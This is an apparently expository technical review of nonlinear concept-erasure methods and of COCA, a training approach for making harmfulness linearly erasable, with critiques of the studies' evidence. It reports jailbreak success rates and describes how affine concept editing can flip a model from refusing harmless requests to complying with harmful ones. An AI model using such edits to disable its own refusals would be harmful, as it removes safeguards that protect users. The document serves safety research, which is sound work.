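Kernelised erasure, from 2022, applies linear erasers in a feature space defined by a kernel. A *kernel* k(x, x′) measures how similar two activations are by implicitly mapping each activation x to a longer list of features φ(x) and taking the dot product of the two lists. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues moved R-LACE's game between probe and projection into such a feature space, and Shao and colleagues did the same with SAL. A probe that is linear in the features is usually nonlinear in the activation, so this blocks some nonlinear probes.

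In the four-cluster example, the product x1·x2 determines the label. A linear eraser applied to the features x1, x2 and x1·x2 deletes the product, so no linear combination of the three can then separate the classes. But x1 and x2 remain, and multiplying them recovers the product. In practice, too, protection against one kernel didn't carry over to others. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that linear erasure in a feature space makes the features fully independent of the concept only if they are roughly normally distributed.

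### Applying the kernel after the edit

Later methods apply the feature map to the edited activation r(X), so that the eraser has to allow for whatever a probe might compute from its output. The *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, is the distance between the two class means in feature space:

MMD² = ‖E[φ(r(X)) | Z = 1] − E[φ(r(X)) | Z = 0]‖²

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), which corresponds to infinitely many features. With this kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two classes have identical distributions. MMD² is the sum of the average kernel values within each class, minus twice the average kernel value between classes, so computing it requires only the distances between pairs of activations.

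For the unedited four clusters, the ordinary class means are equal, but MMD² is (1 − e^(−2/σ²))², or about 0.40 when σ² = 2. Deleting x2 reduces MMD² to zero.

The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) is the squared size of the covariance between φ(r(X)) and the label. It extends LEACE's zero-covariance condition to infinitely many features. For a yes/no concept coded as 0 and 1, with a share p of examples labelled 1, HSIC equals p²(1 − p)²·MMD², so the two measures are interchangeable.

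With unlimited data, a value of zero means full independence, but a small value on a finite sample is much weaker evidence. A badly chosen σ can make a concept look absent when it is fully present. With σ = 10, for example, MMD² on the four clusters is only 0.0004, about what two samples of 100 activations from identical distributions would produce by chance.

### Deleting directions until the distributions match

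In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) keep the edit linear and use MMD to choose what to delete. Their method, LEOPARD, takes labelled activations and the number r of dimensions to keep.

1. Write the projection as P = UUᵀ, where U has r columns.
2. Compute MMD² between the projected classes, plus a penalty γ‖UᵀU − I‖² that keeps P close to an orthogonal projection.
3. Adjust U by gradient descent, and repeat.
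4. Replace the final P with the nearest exact orthogonal projection of rank r.

They add up five Gaussian kernels, with widths from one-eighth to twice the average distance between activations, so that the method depends less on any single value of σ.

Unlike LEACE, LEOPARD can find the deletion of x2 that solves the four-cluster problem. But it can't help in the earlier example where harmfulness is the sign of a single coordinate.

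The main test used frozen BERT activations from Bias in Bios. Before the edit, a neural probe predicted gender with 99.4% accuracy, and another predicted profession with 80.0%. When the edit left 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions, gender accuracy fell to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% from always guessing the more common gender, but profession accuracy also fell, to 65.5%. With 50 dimensions left, both accuracies were 54.1%. LEACE deletes one dimension from the same activations, so a linear edit has to remove far more dimensions to guard against nonlinear predictors.

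These results come from a cascaded version that applies an orthogonal form of LEACE before the search. Without that step, LEOPARD still left gender at 58.8% and profession at 53.4% when it kept only 10 dimensions. MMD compares all features of the two distributions at once, and reducing it doesn't force the ordinary means to be exactly equal, so a strong linear signal can survive the search.

Nonlinear erasure methods can outperform projections. On DIAL, a set of tweets labelled by sentiment and by whether they are in African-American English, LEOPARD reduced accuracy on dialect from 88.0% to 57.2% and on sentiment from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, train neural networks that spread out the activations within each class. They reduced accuracy on dialect to 53.7% and kept accuracy on sentiment at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute LEOPARD's result to its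 restriction to projections.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure of leakage. On Bias in Bios, gender could be predicted more accurately after FaRM (58.8%) than after LEOPARD. But the *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with a probe's help, was also higher after FaRM (237 kilobits) than after LEOPARD (about 193), which means FaRM hid gender better by that measure.

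### Reshaping activations in rounds

Obliviator, a method by Akbari and colleagues, can make nonlinear edits. It trains a series of small neural networks, one per round, each taking the previous round's output as its input. Xi is the current version of the activation, and V is the output of the network in round i.

1. Train the network to minimise HSIC(V, Z) − τ1·HSIC(V, Xi) − τ2·HSIC(V, X) − τ3·HSIC(V, Y). The first term removes the concept, and the others reward it for keeping the current activation, the original activation and the benign label visible.
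2. Search for functions of V that covary as strongly as possible with Xi, X and Y but have zero covariance with Z.
3. Use the values of the best of these functions as the next round's input.

The unsupervised version has no benign labels and leaves out the Y terms. Step 2 resembles the kernelised erasure of 2022 in that it imposes zero covariance in a feature space and, on its own, would leave the concept readable. It is used here to make the benign content easier for the next network to find. When Akbari and colleagues trained one network with the same loss and no rounds, gender and profession accuracy both fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated before gender accuracy reached chance.

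After every round, they train new probes for gender and profession and plot one accuracy against the other. This *utility-erasure curve* shows how much benign accuracy falls with each further step of erasure, which a single final score would not show. Erasure also slows toward the end. On frozen BERT, the unsupervised version took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to chance.

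Akbari and colleagues report that erasing gender reduces profession accuracy less in more capable models. The trade-off curves for GPT-2 and BERT were similar, but those for Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B were better. On DeepSeek, the supervised version reduced gender prediction to chance with only a mild loss of profession accuracy. They conclude that more capable models disentangle gender and profession better, and that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and may not reflect a real-world link between the two.

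The second conclusion is well supported. Every model is tested on the same biographies and labels, so the loss that no edit can avoid is also the same, and any difference between the curves must come from the activations or the eraser. The first conclusion is less well supported, because nobody measured disentanglement separately and the two models with better curves also have much longer activations (2,048 and 4,096 coordinates, against 768 for BERT and GPT-2).

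A rerun by Simai and colleagues supports only part of the finding. Supervised Obliviator lowered profession accuracy from 80.5% on the unedited activations to about 61% on BERT, and from 84.8% to about 70% on DeepSeek, at similar levels of gender leakage. The loss was smaller on DeepSeek, about 15 points compared with 20 on BERT, but still substantial. Simai and colleagues give a range of 50% to 70% for the two versions of Obliviator on DeepSeek. If the 50% belongs to the unsupervised version, that version lost more accuracy on DeepSeek than on BERT, where its accuracy was about 56%.

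Erasing a concept does more damage to benign information when the two are correlated, as the theory predicts. Akbari and colleagues resampled the DIAL tweets to vary the share of happy tweets written in African-American English from 50% to 80%, with the opposite mix among sad tweets. They then reduced the accuracy of dialect prediction to 55%.

| Share of happy tweets in African-American English | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy after |
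|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

They attribute the growing loss to biased estimates of HSIC, but some of it would remain even with perfect estimates. When two balanced labels agree 80% of the time, fully hiding one limits accuracy on the other to at most 70%, assuming the test tweets have the same mix. The measured accuracy was well below that limit, so a better eraser might have preserved more of it.

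### Staying close to natural activations

MANCE guides erasure with a neural probe instead of a kernel. Avitan and Goldberg start from the hypothesis that activations from natural text lie near a curved, lower-dimensional surface, or *manifold*, within activation space. In a simple picture, the activations for the days of the week form a circle. Moving a day's activation along the circle brings it close to another day's, while moving it off the circle gives an activation that no text produces. Among edits that remove the same amount of a concept, those that stay on the manifold should therefore do less damage to everything else.

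The manifold is unknown, so MANCE estimates it separately around each activation x:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept.
2. Find the unedited activations nearest to x, and compute the directions in which they vary most.
3. Take the gradient of the probe's output at x, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Keep only the part that lies along the directions from step 2, giving more weight to those with more variation, and scale the result to a vector u of length 1.
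4. Replace x with x − λ(x·u)u. Choose λ as large as possible, up to a fixed maximum, without moving x further than a set fraction of its average distance to its neighbours.
5. Repeat, and retrain the probe every eight rounds.

MANCE's output has as many coordinates as its input, so a researcher could put it back into the language model. Obliviator's output generally doesn't fit, and at one point in a run on fine-tuned BERT it had shrunk to three coordinates. MANCE doesn't guarantee that its output is independent of the erased concept, even with unlimited data, because it only removes what its probes find.

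Two variants run a closed-form step first. MANCE+ applies LEACE, and MANCE++ adds the covariance step described earlier, which deletes two more directions.

Avitan and Goldberg tested all of these methods on middle-layer activations from 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts: gender, sycophancy and the safety of a response. For each concept, they chose one benign label and limited how far accuracy on that label could fall. The table gives each method's average leakage, in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The average covers only the combinations of model and concept that stayed within the limit, and the number in brackets shows how many of the 39 did.

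| Method | Limit of 1 point | Limit of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (38) | 18.6 (39) |
| LEACE and covariance step | 9.6 (30) | 8.9 (38) |
| Obliviator | 4.3 (39) | 4.0 (39) |
| MANCE | 5.3 (35) | 2.0 (39) |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 (38) | 1.0 (39) |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 (33) | 0.0 (37) |

Starting with LEACE clearly helps because it removes the strongest part of the signal in one exact step. Otherwise, MANCE would have to remove that part through many small local moves. The covariance step brings leakage to zero under the looser limit, but it also makes more combinations exceed the stricter one.

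The zeros in the table make the iterative methods look slightly better than they are, because Avitan and Goldberg report the round with leakage closest to zero for each method and use the test scores to pick it. Each test set has 2,400 examples, so the accuracies have a sampling error of about one point, and some of the apparent success comes from choosing the best of many noisy rounds. The comparison with Obliviator is also unclear, because another table in the same paper shows it within the 1-point limit in only 13 combinations, not 39.

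To test the hypothesis, they ran MANCE++ without the manifold constraint. Leakage rose to 5.7 points under the strict limit, and only 20 combinations stayed within it. They attribute the difference to the constraint, but the comparison version also removes the cap on how far each activation can move and uses λ = 29.3, the average from MANCE++, for every activation.

Using that average can move some activations far beyond the cap. Suppose the cap is 0.3 and two activations have x·u equal to 0.01 and 1. MANCE++ would use λ = 30 for the first and 0.3 for the second, moving each by 0.3. The average λ, about 15, would move the first by 0.15 and the second by 15, which is 50 times the cap. An edit that large would damage benign information whether or not it followed the manifold. A fair test would keep the cap and remove only the manifold constraint. Without such a test, the hypothesis remains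 plausible but largely untested.

### Letting the label carry the concept

Simai and colleagues' method trains two small networks together. An encoder e turns the activation into a code V = e(X) with 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild the activation from the code and the concept label. The loss is

‖X − d(V, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(V, Z)

Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises the code if it does. Gradient descent trains both networks on the same loss, with no adversary and no benign labels. After training, the code is the erased representation.

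The reconstruction term has a good justification. If V is independent of Z, then

I(X; V) = H(X | Z) − H(X | V, Z)

The first term on the right depends only on the data. The second is the uncertainty about the activation that remains once the code and the label are known, and perfect reconstruction makes it zero. The code then keeps H(X | Z) of information, the most any eraser can keep under full independence. Obliviator's HSIC terms don't have this property. With a fixed kernel, multiplying the code by a small number lowers its HSIC with X without losing any information. Obliviator prevents this by normalising its outputs, but HSIC still gives more weight to information that suits the kernel.

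However, the theorem covers what someone could recover from the code *and the label*. In the earlier example with activations spread between −1 and 1, a decoder given the label can rebuild the activation exactly after either the shift or the fold. The two are equally good by this criterion, but only the fold kept the benign label Y readable. So a perfect score on the training loss doesn't guarantee that a particular benign probe will work.

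The guarantee also assumes perfect reconstruction and independence, which training only approximates. To check independence, Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC between dialect labels and codes from held-out DIAL tweets, then compared it with the values from 500 shuffles of the labels. At the 5% level they used, independent data would fail this test in about 1 of 20 samples. With 1,000 tweets per sample, none of 20 samples failed. With 5,000, 13 of 20 failed on one version of the dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. The codes therefore still depend on dialect, though detecting this takes a few thousand tweets.

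### Comparing results on Bias in Bios

Three of the four methods have results for frozen BERT activations from Bias in Bios. Before erasure, probes on these activations predict gender with about 99.4% accuracy and profession with about 80%. The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues' rerun, because Akbari and colleagues show theirs only as curves.

| Eraser | Gender after | Profession after |
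|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, unsupervised | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, supervised | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder-decoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The encoder-decoder looks best by a wide margin, and it also did better than Obliviator on the three other language models. On DeepSeek, it kept profession accuracy at 76.3%, with gender accuracy at about 57%. On Llama, it kept profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy, so erasure there was far from complete.

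The rows from different papers are not strictly comparable. Saillenfest and Lemberger average the accuracy of their gender probes over five runs. Simai and colleagues train a deeper probe three times and take the highest accuracy, which raises the measured leakage. However, they also report only the best of five training runs for each eraser, which makes the trade-off look better. LEOPARD's apparent advantage over Obliviator may therefore be due to differences in the probes. The table omits MANCE because its gender tests used other language models, a middle layer and a sample of 12,000 biographies.

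Akbari and colleagues showed how much the choice of probe matters when they tested a single deep network as an eraser. Their neural probes scored no better than chance on its output, which would normally count as success. A support vector machine (a different kind of classifier) scored around 80% on the same output. When they reduced the number of dimensions and retrained the neural probes, those also reached about 80%. The output still contained the concept, but in a form that the first probes had trouble learning. Akbari and colleagues now take the highest score from ten probes of two kinds.

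Simai and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap on one version of DIAL. A neural probe predicted dialect from their codes with 52.9% accuracy and a nearest-neighbor classifier with 57.3%, where chance is 50.1%.

### Evidence on harmful concepts

Most of these experiments erase gender or dialect from stored activations and never run the language model afterwards. Gender in a biography is also an unusually easy target, because the label is clear and a few words are usually enough to determine it.

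Avitan and Goldberg ran the broadest test of a harmful concept, erasing safety while protecting helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of model responses with human labels for both. Under the 1-point limit, MANCE++ brought a new probe to within half a point of chance on 11 of 13 models. That is the most encouraging result so far for erasing harm nonlinearly. But the probe was a small network trained on 7,200 examples, and the permutation tests on dialect show that a sample of that size can easily miss remaining dependence. Helpfulness was also the only benign label, so the experiment did not test the effect on mathematics or code.

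Toxicity was much harder to erase. Simai and colleagues trained their encoder-decoder on the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B, using toxic and non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They then replaced each activation with the decoder's reconstruction under the label "non-toxic". A probe predicted prompt toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before the edit, and new probes still reached 77.1% afterwards, where chance is 50%. Topic alone predicted toxicity with 71.4% accuracy, so reducing the probes to chance would have required destroying much of the information about topic.

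The edited model also stopped writing usable text. The *perplexity* of its text, or how surprising the unedited model finds it, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Rebuilding activations without changing the label did about the same damage, so reconstruction error caused the problem, not the removal of toxicity. Unlike the probes in the Bias in Bios tests, a language model's frozen output layer can't be trained to work with an imperfect code. A larger code with 2,048 numbers brought perplexity down to 10.9 and cut the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.050.

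To get fluent text, Simai and colleagues kept the original activation h and added only the decoder's estimate of the difference between toxic and non-toxic:

h + β[d(e(h), non-toxic) − d(e(h), toxic)]

With β = 1, toxicity fell to 0.074 and perplexity rose only to 3.8. Adding one fixed vector to every activation did nearly as well, with toxicity at 0.076 and perplexity at 4.0. So the nonlinear method gained little here, and the version that worked steers the model rather than erasing the concept.

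If these methods completely erased a model's recognition of harmful requests, the model could stop refusing them, because the methods would also remove the nonlinearly encoded information that can keep refusals working after linear erasure.

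## Training a model to encode harmful concepts more linearly

Nonlinear erasers work with a model's existing activations. Yang and colleagues instead aim to change the model so that a linear edit is enough. In the lay summary of the ICML version, they claim that a model separates harmful and benign concepts when it reasons explicitly about each request. Their method, Concept Concentration (COCA), trains the model to reason this way.

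### Answers that name the concept

COCA changes the training answers and leaves the requests alone. In ordinary refusal training, the answer to a harmful request is a short apology. COCA replaces each answer with a longer one, in which the model

1. reasons about what the request asks for,
2. names the concepts in it,
3. checks whether any of them is unsafe, and
4. answers or refuses.

The new answer to a question about cleaning with bleach might name household chemicals as the concept, describe the use as safe, and then give the advice. The training set has 10,000 harmful requests and 60,000 helpful ones. The helpful ones matter because a model trained only on refusals would soon refuse everything.

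Yang and colleagues train on this data with representation-level fine-tuning, which freezes the model's weights and learns small changes to its activations. They tried two such methods, LoFiT and ReFT. The results below are for Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### LoFiT and ReFT are not erasers

*LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) modifies the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. It first learns a scaling factor for every coordinate of every head's output and selects the few per cent of heads whose factors grew largest. It then discards the factors and learns one fixed vector c for each selected head. The finished model adds each head's c to its output z at every token, whatever the request.

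Like steering, a fixed offset removes no information. It shifts every activation in that head by the same amount, which makes harmfulness neither easier nor harder for a new linear probe to read there. Any concentration of the concept must come from how later layers respond to the shift.

ReFT is closer to an eraser. In its standard form, it chooses a few perpendicular directions, stored as the rows of a matrix R, and overwrites the activation's components along them:

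h → h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

W and b are learned. If v is the difference between the harmful and harmless means, the edit changes it to v − RᵀRv + RᵀWv. This is zero only if v lies within the chosen directions and Wv = 0. Training could in principle find such a W, but the loss doesn't encourage it, because it rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering helpful ones, which requires distinguishing between them.

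LoFiT's success is also weak evidence of where a model stores a concept. Yin and colleagues tested it with truthfulness and reasoning tasks on three models, using 3% of the heads. Average accuracy was 73.4% with selected heads and 69.4% with random heads, so selection added only 4 percentage points.

### Jailbreak results

The May 2025 version of the paper gives the average share of jailbreaks that succeeded:

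| Method on LLaMA-3.1-8B | Jailbreak success |
|---|---|
| LoFiT | 44.9% |
| LoFiT with COCA | 10.4% |
| ReFT | 44.3% |
| ReFT with COCA | 22.4% |
| Safety reasoning without concept names | 17.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 7.8% |
| Affine concept editing | 9.3% |

The abstract of the July 2026 revision, *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*, again claims a significant reduction across several interventions and model architectures but gives no figures.

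COCA cut jailbreak success by about three quarters with LoFiT and by half with ReFT, while mathematics and coding scores stayed about level. This is a large practical gain from changing only the training answers, but it depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. The same data left more than twice as many successful jailbreaks under ReFT as under LoFiT.

Circuit breakers did better than either without COCA. This method trains a model to shift its activations on harmful requests away from where they would normally be, which disrupts the answer. Yang and colleagues print garbled outputs from the circuit-breaker model, which would normally count as failed jailbreaks. Most people would prefer a plain refusal, so COCA may be better for users despite its slightly higher figure.

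Yang and colleagues test over-refusal as well as mathematics and coding, because a model could keep its scores on those two and still begin to refuse harmless requests. They also run an ablation with fixed concepts. These tests evaluate the model's replies, so they can show whether it refuses the right requests and whether its choice of concept affects this, but not whether a concept has been erased. Showing erasure requires training probes on the edited activations, and the 2025 version reports no such probes.

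### Why affine concept editing scored so badly

Affine concept editing is the only method in the table that clearly erases something linearly, and it averaged 7.3 on the ordinary benchmarks, compared with about 44 for the other methods. The way the method works suggests that something other than linear erasure caused this collapse. If linear erasure were the cause, the result would count against the whole approach.

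Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, start from the mean activation r⁺ of examples with a behaviour, here refusal, and the mean r⁻ of examples without it. With r = r⁺ − r⁻ and proj(x) for the part of x that lies along r, the edit is

v → v − proj(v) + proj(r⁻) + αr

The first two terms are mean projection, which removes the difference between the classes. The last two put every activation at the same chosen point along r. With α = 0, that point is the average for answered requests, and with α = 1 it is the average for refused ones. The class means are equal on the fitting data at any α, because α changes only the offset.

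So the edit first removes the linear signal that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and then α sets how the model responds to both. Marshall and colleagues intended this effect, which they call standardised steering. At α = 1, their Llama 3 8B model refused to list five things to consider before changing careers. At α = 0, it complied with a harmful request.

Stopping jailbreaks with this edit requires setting α near 1, which also tends to make the model refuse mathematics problems. A benchmark average of 7.3 is about what one would expect from a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests at similar rates.

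A model can still produce fluent text after the direction is deleted. Marshall and colleagues compared plain direction ablation with their own edit at α = 0 on Hermes Eagle, a recurrent language model. Both methods delete the same direction and differ only in the offset. Plain ablation produced strings of random characters, while their edit produced fluent text. Plain ablation had worked without trouble on Llama models.

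A poor choice of layer is the other likely cause. Marshall and colleagues edit one layer near the middle of the network, which they pick by looking at the outputs. They report that editing a badly chosen layer has no effect or produces nonsense. Scoring the same edit at α = 0 on the same benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations. If the scores recovered, the α setting caused the problem, but if they stayed near 7, the cause was the deletion or the layer.

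They also tried LEACE in place of mean projection in preliminary experiments. It didn't help, and in many cases it made control of refusal worse, even though LEACE makes the smaller edit on average. They don't know whether their refusal directions were flawed or whether linear deletion leaves part of refusal in place.

### What the concentration corollary can prove

Yang and colleagues explain COCA's results with a corollary about the cross-covariance between activations and harmfulness. Training on answers that identify unsafe concepts should concentrate this cross-covariance, so that a linear eraser has less to remove. The proof treats training as one small step (a first-order approximation) and assumes that the activations have nearly the same variance in every direction.

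A simplified version shows what each assumption does. Suppose a logistic classifier with weights w reads harmfulness from the activation X and gives it probability p. One gradient step on the classifier's loss, with step size η, moves the activation to

X + η(Z − p)w

Every activation moves along w, harmful ones forwards and harmless ones backwards. The covariance with the label becomes

Cov(X, Z) + η·Cov(Z − p, Z)·w

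The coefficient of w is positive unless the classifier is perfect, so the gap between the class means grows in the direction of w.

The equal-variance assumption, which real activations are far from meeting, makes w point along the existing gap. Without it, w and the gap can point in very different directions, as in the two-coordinate toy data, and the step would tilt the gap instead of just lengthening it.

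A language model also has to write its reply from the same activation, and the loss on the reply pushes the activation too. The full step is

X + η(Z − p)w − η·∂L/∂X

where L is the loss on the reply. This last term can point anywhere, and it can depend on harmfulness in any way the reply does. The 2025 proof leaves it out. For a model trained to refuse or answer, it is hardly a small correction, since the reply is where harmful and harmless requests differ most.

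Even a complete proof of this kind would not settle the main question. For a yes/no label, the cross-covariance is a single vector whether or not the model was trained with COCA, so training can't concentrate it in fewer dimensions. With 55 categories of harm and a class for harmless requests, the cross-covariance could span up to 55 dimensions. A drop in the number it spans would be a real finding, but it would describe only the linear part of the signal.

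What linear erasure needs from a model is stricter than a large or tidy gap between means. Suppose the activation has the form

X = m + Z·v + N

where m and v are fixed and N varies from request to request but is independent of Z. Any matrix P with Pv = 0 then turns X into Pm + PN, which is fully independent of harmfulness. Here linear guardedness and full independence come to the same thing, and one deletion defeats every probe. The condition is that harmful and harmless activations have the same distribution except for a shift.

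Separating harmful and harmless requests well along one direction doesn't guarantee that deleting that direction removes the distinction. For example, a model might have one coordinate that is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, and a second with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 for harmful requests and 1 for harmless ones. After the first coordinate is deleted, a probe can still use the second to classify requests with 66% accuracy, as in an earlier example. If training changes the first coordinate to 10 and −10 and leaves the second unchanged, the classes are ten times further apart and any plot would look much cleaner, but the probe still scores 66% after the deletion.

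To test for the shift, a researcher could delete the difference in means and train nonlinear probes on what is left, doing this both before and after COCA. If COCA makes harmfulness more linear in the sense that matters for erasure, the probes should do worse after COCA.

### What the PCA plots show

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. In a plot of the first two, harmful and benign requests look better separated after COCA.

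PCA chooses its directions without using the labels, so two groups that overlap in the plot may be perfectly separable along a third direction. Groups that look separate may also differ in thousands of dimensions that the plot leaves out. The plots are reasonable evidence that the trained model distinguishes jailbreaks from ordinary requests more strongly, but they are no evidence that a linear deletion removes everything harmful.

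Safety training that doesn't name concepts can produce similar plots. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, plotted activations from the 22nd layer of several models. After ordinary refusal training, plain harmful requests formed their own group, but jailbreaks were mixed in with helpful requests. Nearly all attacks were clearly separated from helpful requests after three other kinds of safety training: circuit breakers, latent adversarial training, which trains a model to stay safe while its activations are disturbed, and the paper's own method, which teaches the model to reason.

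The simplest interpretation of the plots is that a model that reliably refuses jailbreaks has activations that distinguish them from other prompts. Good refusal training in general would produce this separation, so the plots don't show that concentration caused it.

### Reasoning without concept names

The reasoning method is the most useful comparison for COCA because it includes the reasoning but not the explicit concept labels. Wang, Qin and colleagues had GPT-4o write step-by-step answers under written guidelines, kept those that followed the guidelines and ended in a refusal, and trained a model on them with the guidelines removed. As it answers, the model checks whether its answer is safe, scores its reasoning between 0 and 1, and bases its final reply on the lowest score.

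In their own tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B, four kinds of unfamiliar attack succeeded on average about 61% of the time after ordinary refusal training and 16% after training on reasoning. Yang and colleagues report a 17.1% attack success rate after training on reasoning, which is better than COCA with ReFT but worse than COCA with LoFiT.

The comparison shows that reasoning without concept names can produce most of an improvement as large as the drop from 44.9% to 10.4%. Reasoning alone would account for about four fifths of that drop, but this fraction isn't reliable because Wang and colleagues normally train all the weights of an 8B model, while LoFiT trains a set of offsets. To isolate the effect of naming the concepts, one could train LoFiT on two sets of answers of the same length, to the same requests, with the concepts named in only one set.

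An ablation on reasoning suggests where else the benefit could come from. With a small training set, one type of attack succeeded 31.5% of the time after refusal training and 30.0% after training on reasoning steps alone, so reasoning by itself hardly helped. Adding reflection and a safety score brought it to 11.0%, and requiring the reply to follow from the score brought it to 4.5%. Before that last change, the model could give its own draft a safety score of 0.0 and then write the harmful answer anyway. (On another type of attack, reasoning steps alone were enough, and success fell from 50.0% to 2.5%.)

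COCA's answers also include a check for unsafe concepts and a decision based on it. Once the model has written that a request involves an unsafe concept, every later token can attend to those words, which makes refusing much easier. The improvement may therefore come from this written text, without any change in how the model encodes the request.

Wang and colleagues propose that refusal-trained models already contain enough safety knowledge but fail to use it. When they sampled up to 128 replies to each attack and counted only the safest, attack success fell by an average of 60%. Random refusals could explain some of this drop, because a model that refused 3% of all requests at random would refuse at least once in 128 tries 98% of the time. Running the same test on harmless requests would show how much of the drop comes from safety knowledge. If Wang and colleagues are right, though, the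 models already encoded harmfulness before the training on reasoning, and neither method needs to reorganise the model's representations to work.

Including reasoning in the training answers can also hide damage from the edit. In a small-data test, Wang and colleagues' 8B model solved 8.3% of school mathematics problems after ordinary refusal training and 66.9% after training on answers with reasoning, apparently because it had learned to work through problems step by step. With 30,000 helpful examples, the scores were much closer, at 63.1% and 68.2%. COCA has 60,000, so the effect on its scores is probably small, but an unchanged score could still combine a small gain from reasoning with a small loss from the edit.

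### Building the geometry in directly

Training can directly target a desired arrangement of concepts inside a model. COCA instead supervises what the model writes, and a model can get better at naming concepts without organising them better internally.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) studies image classifiers that predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, before they predict the class. On two standard datasets, one of birds and one of animals, a newer design predicted both concepts and classes more accurately than an older one, but scored lower on a measure of how well its internal features were organised around the concepts. Adding a separate training term that acts on the similarity between the network's filters improved this organisation without reducing accuracy. These are small vision models, so for COCA the result is only a warning that correct output labels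 don't guarantee well-organised internal features.

Fraser and Wielopolski (2026), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, go further and choose the target concept's direction in advance. During training, they scale every activation to a fixed length, push different examples apart, and pull a few labelled examples of the target concept towards the chosen direction. In their setting, labelling fewer than 0.1% of examples was enough. The model learns to represent other concepts around this direction, and the researchers can later remove the target concept without searching for its direction.

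This addresses entanglement more directly than COCA does, but the tests so far are very small. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, the model processes colours through a four-coordinate layer, with red anchored at (1, 0, 0, 0). The edit projects out the first coordinate, which is a plain orthogonal deletion.

Even in this model, where the concept has a single known direction and the edit deletes all of it, a nonlinear probe can still recover information about the concept. Every activation has length 1, so if the deleted coordinate is c, the remaining three coordinates have a combined length of √(1 − c²). A colour with c = 0.8 keeps a length of 0.6, and a colour with no red component keeps a length of 1. A probe that measures length can therefore recover the size of c but not its sign, unless the edit also rescales the remaining coordinates to a fixed length.

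Language models also rescale their activations, usually before each attention and feed-forward step. With thousands of coordinates, deleting one normally changes the length very little, so this leak would be faint. A harder problem is that anchoring has to happen during training and needs labels for the concept in advance. Red is easy to label, but for harmfulness someone would have to decide which requests belong at the anchor before the model had learned anything. The leftover differences between those requests and the rest would be the same ones that make erasers fitted after training fail.
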